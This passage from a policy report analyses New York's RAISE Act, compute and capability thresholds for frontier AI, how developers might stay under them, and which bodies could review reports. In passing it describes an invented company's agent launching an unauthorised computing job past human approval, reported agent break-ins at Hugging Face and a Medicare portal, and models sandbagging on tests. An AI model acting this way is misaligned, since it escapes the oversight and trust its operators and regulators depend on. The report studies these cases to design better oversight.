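A developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Infobae notes that this warning does not replace the 72-hour report to the state.

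New York's law is stricter than California's in some details. SB 53 lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule for its internal-use summaries, while in New York the state office has to agree to the schedule. The 72 hours also begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company does not necessarily gain time by delaying its formal decision. But the two laws define a critical safety incident the same way, so Tarn would still not have to report its unauthorised training job in October.

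The Act exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities, as well as Empire AI, a research consortium, according to New York State Senate's *Exceptions* (2026). Universities can easily take in more than $500 million a year, so without this exemption, one that trained a frontier model might count as a large developer. The Act's definition of a "person" who can be a developer also covers only nongovernmental bodies, so a government laboratory that built strong AI would not have to register. This is a large omission if states come to run such projects.

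### The portal

Registration opened on 10 November 2026 through an online portal run by DIGIT, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Infobae and The Paypers both name OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have to register, but neither names a company that has done so. The published list should eventually show which companies have registered. The Paypers reports that a spokesperson declined to say how the state would act against companies that fail to register. A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

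New York's register will contain little information about developers and none about their models. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a company to give its names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. A privately held company has to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded one has to name only owners of at least half. McKernon and colleagues, by contrast, want to register models as well as developers.

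The table combines the two into one entry for Tarn, with invented details. In this example, Tarn earns more than $500 million a year and has engineers in New York who use its model.

| Field | Tarn's entry | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Names used in business | Tarn AI, Inc.; Tarn Labs | New York |
| Main address | Portland, Oregon | New York |
| Offices in the state | One, in Brooklyn | New York |
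| Owners of 5% or more | Founder, 31%; an investment fund, 22%; a chip maker, 9% | New York |
| Former owners of 5% or more | A second fund, which sold its stake two years ago | New York |
| Contacts | General counsel, head of safety, head of security | New York |
| Open or closed model | Closed | McKernon and colleagues |
| Size | 2 trillion parameters | McKernon and colleagues |
| Compute | 3 × 10^26 operations | McKernon and colleagues |
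| Training data | 30 trillion tokens of web pages, licensed books and code | McKernon and colleagues |
| Architecture | Transformer, the usual design for language models | McKernon and colleagues |
| Hardware | 23,000 chips in one data centre | McKernon and colleagues |
| Security | Encrypted weights; 12 people can copy them | McKernon and colleagues |
| Tests | Scores on programming, biology and hacking tests | McKernon and colleagues |
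| Functions | Programming and research assistance | McKernon and colleagues |
| Monitoring after release | Automated detection of misuse | McKernon and colleagues |

The ownership rows help officials spot investors that rival developers share. If the chip maker also owned 9% of Kestrel, Tarn's rival, officials would want to know that before relying on either company's account of the other.

Officials can check some of the technical rows against each other. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second in practice, 23,000 chips perform 2.3 × 10^19. A run of 150 days lasts about 13 million seconds, so the total is about 3 × 10^26, as Tarn stated. If Tarn had claimed 9 × 10^25 to stay under the threshold, that would have accounted for only about 45 days of the run, and an official could have asked about the other 105. The check fails if Tarn understates both its chips and its compute, but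 then both false figures have to be consistent with its electricity bills.

### When Tarn would appear on New York's list

Tarn would probably have to file by 1 March, when it starts its run, because the Act, like SB 53, covers a developer from the start of training. A lawyer for Tarn could argue that a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so Tarn would have none to register until about 20 April. The state office could settle the question using its power to make rules that implement the Act.

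If Tarn had trained a frontier model before, it would already be on the list, and the new run would probably change nothing in its entry. New York is therefore more likely to learn of the new model from the quarterly summaries than from the register. Tarn's engineers start using the model in August, so a summary of any risk assessment from that quarter is due by 30 October, and another by 30 January. Both are due before the public release in February, but the Act's text does not require a summary to mention the October incident.

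Coverage depends too much on Tarn's Brooklyn office, because the Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. If Tarn trained its model in Oregon and only its Oregon staff used it, the Act would apparently not cover the model until Tarn offered it to New Yorkers. A national register would close this gap.

### Creeping powers, small developers and evasion

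Opponents of registers worry that they will turn into licences, and some supporters give them reason to. Hadfield and colleagues call registration "an important foundational step" towards licensing where policymakers want it. New York's governor was planning to go further before the portal opened. She said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that she will look for ways to build on the Act in the coming months.

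The Act makes some kinds of expansion much easier than others. It lets the state office consider further reporting and publication requirements, so officials could probably ask registered companies about planned training runs without a new law. Refusing registration would very likely require a new law, because the Act contains no such power. Legislators could also introduce licensing without having a register first. A register would make licensing easier to introduce, because the companies would already be identified and the officials trained, but it would also give legislators better evidence about whether licensing is needed. REACH suggests that registration and licensing can coexist, since it requires registration for thousands of chemicals but special authorisation only for substances of high concern.

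The worry about small developers was a stronger objection to the first version of the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's warning, when she signed that version, of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Under the final version, a start-up with $20 million in revenue does not have to register, publish a framework or send quarterly summaries, even if it trains a frontier model. It does have to report critical incidents and publish a page of basic facts about each model it releases, most of which its customers would expect anyway.

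Few small companies could cross the compute threshold. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, 10^26 operations take about 28 million chip-hours. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, a single run costs $56 million, before salaries and failed experiments. Filling in a registration form would add little to that cost.

More seriously, the revenue threshold would exempt a laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors but no product. It would have little or no revenue, so it would not have to register, however much compute it used. Yet the early proposals were meant to reveal projects such as a laboratory that plans to sell nothing until it has built strong AI. Requiring developers to register if they exceed a threshold for either revenue or compute spending would cover such laboratories without affecting most start-ups.

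Evasion is harder to deal with. Hadfield and colleagues accept that nearly all the companies that comply will mean no harm. They argue that the register still helps, because officials can look more closely at any company that refuses such a modest requirement. This works when a company openly sells an unregistered model, but it works badly when a company trains one in secret, since officials cannot notice a missing entry for a project they have never heard of. A secret project may also have no customers who could check whether it is registered.

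A register is more useful against developers who evade it once another source has exposed them. If an employee reports an undeclared training run at Tarn, officials can check the claim against the register the same afternoon and open a case without waiting for the run to cause harm. If the developer is foreign, officials may have a case but no practical way to collect a fine.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal belonged to OpenAI, a well-known company that New York expects to register. This also weakens the objection, which assumes that the companies of most concern are the ones that hide. Officials already know the names and addresses of companies like OpenAI. They need to know what the models are doing inside these companies, which New York will learn mainly from the quarterly summaries.

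## Deciding which projects are covered

Developers must report or register only projects that cross a legal threshold, so the threshold largely determines what officials learn. Some early proposals relied on intelligence. Karnow wanted insurance premiums to rise with an agent's intelligence, and Yampolskiy and Fox wanted experts to separate narrow software from research that might lead to AGI. Recent American state laws use computing power and revenue, which are easier to measure but are weaker indicators of how dangerous a model is.

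### Why no law relies on an intelligence test

A model can be excellent at one task and poor at another, so a single number describes it badly. Suppose a law covers models that average at least 70 out of 100 on two tests, one of hacking and one of biology. The law would cover a model that scores 70 on both but miss one that scores 95 on hacking and 35 on biology, even though the second model is better at hacking.

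Nobody can test a model before it exists, so an early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have relied on developers' forecasts. According to LegiPlex, a developer would have had to determine before training whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. Forecasters disagree widely about what future models will be able to do.

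Ability also depends on the software around the model, often called a harness, which controls what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores from the same day: 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A law covering models that score at least 80% would have covered Astra if it was tested with the second harness, but not with the first.

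A regulator could require everyone to use the standard harness, as the foundation does when it compares models. The scores would then be comparable, but they would understate what the developer's own engineers can get out of the model.

Combining models causes similar trouble. The Watershed's essay *Turing Police* (2026) describes a product called Fusion that combines Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 and reportedly gets better test results than Fable 5 alone. The essay does not examine those results, but the combination still poses a legal problem because it has no training run of its own. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists access to tools and combination with other software among the "post-training modifications" that can change what a model can do.

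Two legal texts nevertheless come close to an intelligence threshold. The EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to establish, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) note in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the May 2024 draft of SB 1047 went further. It would have covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. But no known model had used that much compute by the end of 2024, so developers would have had to compare their models with a hypothetical one. The legislature dropped the wording.

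### A threshold on a capability index

A government that wanted an intelligence threshold today would probably start with a composite score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines results from many tests by estimating how difficult each test is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that took different tests. GPT-4 scores 125.8, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

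A law could require developers to register any model that scores above 150. Unlike a compute threshold, this rule would still cover an equally capable model built with less compute. It would also be harder to manipulate than a threshold on one test.

But the score is available only after training, and it changes when Epoch AI revises its calculations. OpenAI's o1 has 142.3 points in one edition and 142.7 in a later one, so with a threshold of 142.5, a private organisation's revision would in effect have changed the law to cover o1. To avoid this, the state would need to set the tests and the method itself, and then replace the tests as models mastered them.

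The threshold would also fall behind the best models. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a threshold set at the level of the best model would be 28 points behind after two years, and many ordinary products might exceed it. That is acceptable if the law is meant to cover all models above a fixed level of danger, but not if it is meant to cover only the frontier. An index therefore seems more useful as a second test to catch models that a compute threshold has missed than as the only test.

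### Comparing the candidates

| Threshold | When the developer knows | How to game it | Whom it wrongly includes | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Approximately before the run | Learn from a larger model, or use more compute for each answer | Developers of large but harmless models | Unusually efficient developers |
| Measured capability | After testing the model | Choose favourable tests, or make the model underperform | Developers of models that do well only on tests | Developers of models with dangerous abilities that nobody tested |
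| Spending on training | Approximately before the run | Move costs outside the definition | Wasteful developers | Developers that benefit from falling prices |
| Annual revenue | After the year ends | Delay sales | Large firms with minor AI projects | Laboratories that live on investors' money |
| Compute and revenue | When it knows both | Stay below either one | Fewer developers than either alone | Every developer that either one misses |
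| Compute or capability | When it passes the first | Stay below both | Every developer that either one wrongly includes | Fewer developers than either alone |

The last two rows show why it matters whether two thresholds are joined with "and" or "or". Using "and" protects small companies but adds a way to avoid coverage, while using "or" makes coverage harder to avoid but removes that protection.

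Capability is the measure most closely connected to danger, but it is also the easiest to dispute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that small changes in the wording of a question can change the answers a lot, and that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability. A company can choose tests that suit it or train a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A deceptive model might also sandbag on its own.

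As computing power gets cheaper, a spending threshold fixed in dollars exempts larger training runs, even if legislators don't change it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first text of the RAISE Act, covered an ordinary model only if its developer used more than 10^26 operations and the compute for the final training run cost over $100 million. A separate clause dealt with models trained on a larger model's outputs. The text valued compute at average cloud prices, so a developer could not avoid coverage by negotiating a discount. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, so a developer needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. They also cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a developer could have used about 2.8 × 10^26 operations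 for $100 million by 2026.

The final text of New York's frontier AI law uses California's compute and revenue thresholds instead of a cost threshold, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds.

Revenue is easy to check against a company's accounts, and these laws include affiliates' revenue, so a developer gains nothing by dividing its sales among subsidiaries. But the measure is slow because all three laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. A laboratory whose revenue first passes $500 million in March 2027 becomes a large developer only in January 2028. California's legislature also knew that revenue was a poor guide to danger. In the findings of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, it acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic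 risk in future and that the state may then need another law.

The EU Act's list of criteria also includes the number of users and the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. The number of users shows how many people a failure could affect, but a model has no customers until its release. Anyone with the model can count its parameters, but developers can remove many of them after training without making the model much less capable.

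### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (its active parameters), which in many large models is only some of the total. D is the number of tokens in training. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

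Tarn's rival Kestrel trains a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters on 3.5 × 10^13 tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 8.4 × 10^25

This is 16% below the American threshold. Kestrel then uses 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and learns from its successes, bringing the total to 1.04 × 10^26. California, New York and Illinois count this later training, so Kestrel has a frontier model. If Kestrel intended to do the reinforcement learning all along, California's law covers Kestrel from the start of the first run.

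With totals this close to the threshold, it matters which operations count. During reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts, which takes about 2N operations per token, and is then trained on them, which takes about 6N. If it is trained on everything it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute, or 0.5 × 10^25 operations. Without generation, Kestrel's total is 9.9 × 10^25, which is 1% below the threshold. SB 53 includes "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally covers both generation and training. The EU Act's recitals are clearer because they specifically mention generating synthetic data. American regulators could settle the question with a sentence of guidance.

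Heim and Koessler advised counting only the compute used in pre-training, the first stage of training. Developers typically used about 1% as much compute for later training, and measuring again after every small adjustment would have inconvenienced thousands of companies that adapt existing models. That advice made sense in 2024 but is now outdated, because developers do reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. Kestrel's reinforcement learning used 24% as much compute as its pre-training.

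Pistillo and Villalobos offer a compromise, which is to count later training only if it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They derive the figure from experiments on how a language model's error falls as training compute rises. Random variation in the error was about 1%, so they treat an improvement of 2% as real. On their reading of the data, achieving it takes

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, or 14.4% more, which they round up to 15%. Kestrel's reinforcement learning would count, while a hospital that adapted the model to its records with 1% more compute would have nothing to report. The exact percentage is open to argument, since small amounts of training on well-chosen data can sometimes improve a particular skill a lot. An exemption for small adjustments is still sensible.

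### What happens to a fixed threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute required falls by a factor of r each year, and a model takes 10^26 operations to train now, an equally capable one will take 10^26 ÷ r² in two years.

| Improvement per year | Compute needed two years later |
|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 |
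| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 |

At the 3-fold rate, it would take slightly over two years before a laboratory could match a model just above the American threshold while staying below the EU's threshold of 10^25. At the 6-fold rate, it would take about 15 months.

The true rate is uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, or a 2.8-fold improvement per year. Their 95% confidence interval runs from five to 14 months, or from about 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold per year. Their data end in 2023, before developers began using reinforcement learning at today's scale. Heim and Koessler note that researchers also disagree about which measure of performance to use and when in a model's life to apply it. The 3-fold figure is a reasonable central guess, and the 6-fold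 figure is a fast case just outside Ho and colleagues' interval.

Cheaper chips widen the gap further. If 10^26 operations cost $70 million and the price of compute halves every 2.1 years, a developer can match the original model two years later for about $4 million at the 3-fold rate or $1 million at the 6-fold rate, which many more organisations could afford.

A fixed threshold also covers more models each year, because the largest training runs keep growing. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

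These projections depend partly on outsiders' guesses, since most developers do not publish how much compute they use. They also count models rather than companies. A developer with ten frontier models files one registration in New York but must publish information about each model it releases. The registration office could handle 200 models more easily than a unit that examined each one could.

### Ways to stay under the threshold

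A developer can save compute in several ways without losing much capability. Most are ordinary engineering and need not be intended to evade the law, so they are hard to prohibit.

**Splitting the training** is the simplest way to avoid the threshold. A company trains a model to just below the threshold, then later adds more training that is also below it. President Biden's 2023 order did not make clear whether the two amounts should be added together. SB 1047 would have counted later fine-tuning only if the original model was already above the threshold. SB 53 closes most of this gap by counting both amounts.

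The rule is less clear when two companies do the training. Suppose that Kestrel publishes its weights before doing any reinforcement learning, and Plover, another invented laboratory, adds the 2 × 10^25 operations. An amendment in the Illinois General Assembly sensibly treats Plover as a frontier developer if its modified version meets the definition, and does not hold Kestrel responsible for that version. California's definitions contain no comparable provision.

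A laboratory could also train three specialist models with 4 × 10^25 operations each and let a program choose which one answers. It would use 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, but no single model would pass the threshold. A drafter could add up the operations for models that one developer trains to work as a single system, but counting every combination that customers make would be impractical.

**Distillation** trains a new, usually smaller model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a student can need up to 90% less compute than a comparable model trained from scratch, though the saving varies a lot. In one set of experiments they cite, the best students matched ordinary models with 60% less compute. Because students depend on a good teacher, distillation lets others follow the frontier with less compute, but it is less clear that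 it helps anyone advance it.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a loophole that matters especially for secret projects. A company trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student model distilled from it that falls below the threshold. In Europe, the rules may not cover the teacher, because they apply to models on the market. In California, the company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training the teacher, but it would arguably not have to issue a report when it releases the student.

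They suggest that a law could either cover every student model whose teacher was above the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. New York's first text took the first approach, counting a distilled model as a frontier model if its teacher was one and the student's compute cost more than $5 million.

That clause applied only to supervised learning that produced a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a company could argue that it didn't cover a student model that was somewhat weaker than the original, or just as large. The Act also imposed duties only on developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. In the next table, Plover spends $6.3 million distilling Tarn's model into one that meets the clause's definition. The costs are based on Heim and Koessler's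 2024 price.

| Rule | Tarn: 3 × 10^26, $210 million | Kestrel: 1.04 × 10^26, $73 million | Plover: 9 × 10^24, $6.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first text | Covered | Not covered, because the run cost too little | Has a frontier model, but no duties |
| New York, final text | Covered | Covered, with fewer duties if its revenue is $500 million or less | Not covered |
| EU, if the model is sold there | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Not presumed to pose systemic risk |

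The March 2026 amendment removed both the cost threshold and the distillation clause. This extended coverage to Kestrel but made no practical difference to Plover. The amendment mainly helped large developers, whose own distilled models had counted as frontier models under the original text.

**Model expansion** adds new, untrained parameters to an existing model and then continues training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained, which reduced compute by 20% to 76% in studies. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the American threshold for such models to 5 × 10^25, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. To apply a special threshold, though, officials would have to know which technique a developer had used, and developers consider this a trade secret.

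**Using more compute for each answer** is the hardest gap to close. A model can try a problem many times and keep its best attempt, or reason for much longer before it responds. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and programming, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times more per answer can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. By this estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26 if it used 1,000 times more compute per answer.

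The proposed remedy is to convert the extra compute into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the total. This would be very difficult to administer because the conversion rate differs between tasks and the owner can change the amount of compute from one question to the next. The same model could therefore rise above the threshold and fall back below it within a day. Hundreds of models would also be close enough to the threshold to need monitoring.

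Pistillo and Villalobos think the expense may limit the problem, because a company with millions of customers can't afford to multiply the cost of every answer by 1,000. A laboratory working on its next model needs far fewer answers and may gain far more from each one, so the gap is widest for internal research. Quarterly questions about how much computing a company uses to run its internal models, like those Charnock and colleagues propose, would reveal more than any change to the training threshold.

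### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, has argued that compute is a poor guide to risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept much of this. Compute predicts a model's error in training, the error roughly predicts what the model can do, and those abilities partly determine the danger. Because each link is loose, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy".

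Some defenders of compute thresholds support them only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. In their view, crossing a threshold should lead to notification, testing and risk assessment, and the safeguards required should then depend on the test results. Precautions such as tighter security can start at the threshold if the developer is allowed to drop them once the model proves harmless. Similarly, US environmental regulators check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a screening level before doing a full risk assessment.

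Compute has important practical advantages as a measure for deciding which projects are covered. It is a single number that a developer can estimate before training. A cloud company can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code. And because compute is expensive, a compute threshold leaves out most universities and start-ups.

California's experience fits the argument. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether a law should depend on cost and the number of computations or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The main difference is that SB 1047 would have imposed demanding safety duties on developers of models above the threshold, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and report information. If SB 53 covers a harmless model, the developer has to do some unnecessary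 paperwork.

Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, and a compute filter alone cannot prevent it. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria that include capabilities and the number of users. California's definition gives officials no similar power. If Plover's small model turned out to be capable of expert-level hacking, its developer would have no duties under SB 53, even if that capability were public knowledge. Letting officials designate such models, with a right of appeal, would fix this without requiring every developer to test its models' capabilities.

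### Keeping thresholds current

Legislators can define which projects are covered with a precise number, which goes out of date, or a flexible phrase, which is open to dispute. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the general trade-off: specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, while broad principles adapt better. The EU Act uses both, with "high-impact capabilities" as the principle and 10^25 operations as the rule.

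The EU can also change its threshold more easily than California or Illinois. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, without a new Act. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Similarly, the Illinois emergency management agency must publish yearly reports with any changes it recommends, starting in January 2029. That is more than two years away, which is a long wait given how fast algorithms improve.

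California also requires the department to prefer a definition that developers can apply before they start training, that is simple, and that outsiders can verify. These criteria favour compute over a capability index, which developers can't apply before training and which is complex and hard for outsiders to verify. The department must also consider the thresholds in federal and international rules.

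It is unclear whether the compute threshold should be raised or lowered over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because less compute now produces the same abilities. But lowering it to 1.1 × 10^25 after two years would cover developers that had spent only a few million dollars. Heim and Koessler give reasons to raise it. Researchers may learn that models of a certain size are safe, or society may get better at defending itself, for instance by using AI to repair software before attackers find the flaws.

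They also criticise the Act for listing "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason to update the threshold. Cheaper hardware lets more people train a model of a given size, but it does not make that model more capable. Raising the threshold for this reason would save small developers and regulators some work but would mean accepting more risk.

A law could avoid repeated amendments with a moving threshold, such as one-tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. The threshold would rise as larger models were trained, so the number of covered models would grow more slowly than under a fixed threshold. But the law would also stop covering models that remained as dangerous as before.

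The larger obstacle is that developers would have to know how much compute the largest run used, which the companies with the largest runs keep secret. An oversight unit could collect the figures in confidence and publish only the resulting threshold each year. New York's register does not collect these figures.

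## The government unit that receives the information

A threshold determines which developers have to report, but a government also needs staff who can understand the reports, and the power to ask developers questions and act on the answers. Governments have set up several bodies that could do parts of this work, but none has everything it would need to do all of it.

### One report from arrival to decision

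On 30 October, Tarn sends New York a summary of the risks from its internal use of models between July and September. According to the summary, engineers have used the new model since August to write code and design experiments, an automated monitor watches the agents, and a human approves large computing jobs. Tarn leaves out the unauthorised job of 14 October because it falls outside the period. The table shows how a well-equipped unit would handle the summary.

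| Step | What the unit does | Who does it | Clearance | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Records the time and restricts who can open the file | Records and IT security staff | Background check | To require the filing |
| Completeness check | Confirms that Tarn covered every model it uses internally | Lawyer or administrator | Background check | To set a deadline for missing parts |
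| Technical reading | Compares the summary with Tarn's safety framework and earlier filings | Machine-learning engineer, with a security or biology specialist | Government clearance if the tests concern weapons | To bring in outside experts bound to secrecy |
| Follow-up questions | Asks whether any agent has bypassed human approval | The same specialists and a lawyer | As for the reading | To compel answers and records |
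| Sharing | Warns a cyber agency, if others are at risk | Senior official | The recipient needs it too | To pass on confidential material |
| Action or filing | Orders a change, refers the case to a prosecutor, or closes it with a note | Head of the unit and lawyers | As for the reading | To issue orders or go to court |

The follow-up question matters most in this example. If a specialist asks whether any agent has started a job without approval since August, Tarn has to disclose the October job or lie. The specialist can then ask for the log entry, which shows that the agent went far beyond its approved limit. If Tarn promised human approval of large jobs in its published framework, the unit has evidence that Tarn didn't follow it.

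The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the state's office do only some of this. The office must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. The Act does not require it to review the quarterly summaries, although these are the filings most likely to show what a model is doing inside a company. Each large developer must name a contact for officials' questions, but the Act does not state that the company must answer them, or by when. The office could probably fix this with a rule.

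The office may share summaries and incident reports with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to New York's attorney general. It does not have to tell the developer when it shares them. If the federal government introduces an incident-reporting rule about as strict as New York's, the office can let developers follow the federal rule instead, provided they send copies of their reports to New York at the same time.

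The unit's minimum size depends on the range of subjects it must cover, because no single reader can judge claims about hacking, biology, reinforcement learning and the security of model weights. It might need a dozen specialists even in a year when few reports arrive. The routine workload is small. If ten companies each file four summaries a year, and two specialists each spend three days on every summary, the work takes 240 working days, slightly more than one full-time job.

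Most of these people need discretion more than a security clearance. The exceptions are those who read reports on whether a model can help build weapons, because the tests may draw on classified knowledge. A state government can't issue federal clearances, so New York would need a federal agency to sponsor these readers.

### A regulator modelled on nuclear safety

In *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety (written 2019)*, Sam Hilton, writing as weeatquince (2022), proposed a unit with much stronger powers than New York's. He drafted the notes in 2019 as an exercise in applying British nuclear regulation to AI and posted them unedited three years later.

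Hilton's main model was the Office for Nuclear Regulation. By his account, fees from the companies it regulates cover 97% of its costs, and it reports to Parliament. Its inspectors tend to have long experience in the industry. They have legal powers but seldom use them, since a quick, constructive conversation is enough about 90% of the time. Hilton wrote this part largely from memory, so the figures are rough estimates.

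His AI regulator would also employ technical experts as inspectors. Each would have one specialism but could examine most projects. They could enter premises, seize evidence, order improvements and take a company to court. The regulator would be independent of ministers, and a levy on the industry would fund it if the burden was not too great. It would also oversee the government's own use of AI, including by the armed forces, which New York's law does not cover.

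Companies could demonstrate safety however they chose. Inspectors would check random samples of projects and code instead of monitoring everything. A company would need advance permission only in specified extreme cases where the risks were unclear, such as putting driverless cars on public roads.

As with agents' transcripts, random sampling finds common problems much more easily than rare ones. Suppose Tarn has 200 internal projects and an inspector examines ten at random each quarter. If staff skip required approvals in 30% of the projects, the inspector has about a 97% chance of finding at least one case. If only one project is dangerous, the chance of picking it is 5% in a quarter and about 19% over a year. Inspectors would also need to make targeted checks, for example of the projects that use the most compute.

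The nuclear comparison has other limits. A reactor stays on its site, so an inspector can get to know it over years, while Tarn can copy its model in minutes and its engineers can use it from anywhere. This difference is smaller than it looks, because large training runs still need a data centre and an inspector with a desk at Tarn could read the stored logs.

Uncertainty about the hazards is a bigger problem. Nuclear engineers know which failures they fear and can measure radiation, so a regulator can set a limit and let the operator decide how to meet it. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model is safe. Hilton's example of driverless cars is an easy case because officials can count crashes, whereas a developer has no similar way to show that its model will never help someone make a pathogen. Until better measures exist, an AI regulator would probably need more specific rules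 than Hilton wanted, such as requirements to keep logs and have a person approve large jobs.

Hilton's design also omits the site licence, though the licence helps to explain why the inspectors' informal conversations work. British nuclear operators must meet licence conditions all the time, so an operator that ignores a friendly suggestion has a lot to lose. Hilton would require permission only in extreme cases, so Tarn could ignore such a suggestion more safely, at least until the inspector used a formal power.

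The office that regulates nuclear safety also regulates ordinary workplace safety at nuclear sites, and Hilton argues that this lets inspectors infer the likelihood of a serious accident from minor ones. This practice transfers well to AI. Tarn's October job did no harm, but it showed that an agent could get past a human approval, which is useful to know before an agent does something worse.

By 2022 Hilton had changed his mind about several of his other recommendations. He was "very cautious and unsure" about public funding for safety research, which he feared might speed up AI development, and about security clearances for staff at AI companies. He no longer saw much need for a system to record and share data on AI incidents. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins have since made such a system look more valuable than he thought. He remained "very very keen" on regulation if governments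 could do it well, and imagined regulators who would do little most of the time but could "pull the plug" in an emergency.

### The bodies that exist now

The table compares six bodies as of November 2026.

| Body | What it can demand | Staff and money | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT, New York | The filings in the RAISE Act, and more if it writes new rules | First full-time employee announced in September 2026; large developers pay its costs | None by right |
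| Binghamton centre, New York | Nothing | 80 experts; $55 million in initial funding | By agreement |
| EU AI Office | Documents, and access to models that EU law covers | European Commission staff, paid from the EU budget | By right in some cases |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | About $80 million a year | By agreement |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Nothing by its own authority | $10 million a year; acting director | Mainly by agreement |
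| Super Intelligence Force, US | Nothing by its own authority | Led by officials who have other jobs | None of its own |

In New York, DIGIT, the office that receives the reports, hired Marc Gilman as deputy director for implementing the Act. Infobae describes him as a former lawyer and compliance executive at Theta Lake, a technology company, who also teaches law at Fordham University. That background suits him to receiving reports and checking that they are complete, but DIGIT will need other people to read the technical content.

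Some of them may come from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which opened on 10 November. It will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers. Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) reports that its interim directors are Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who runs research at Columbia University. The centre can use the computers of Empire AI, a consortium with about $500 million in public and private backing. Its own money comes from a $30 million gift from a group of donors and $25 million from the state, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026).

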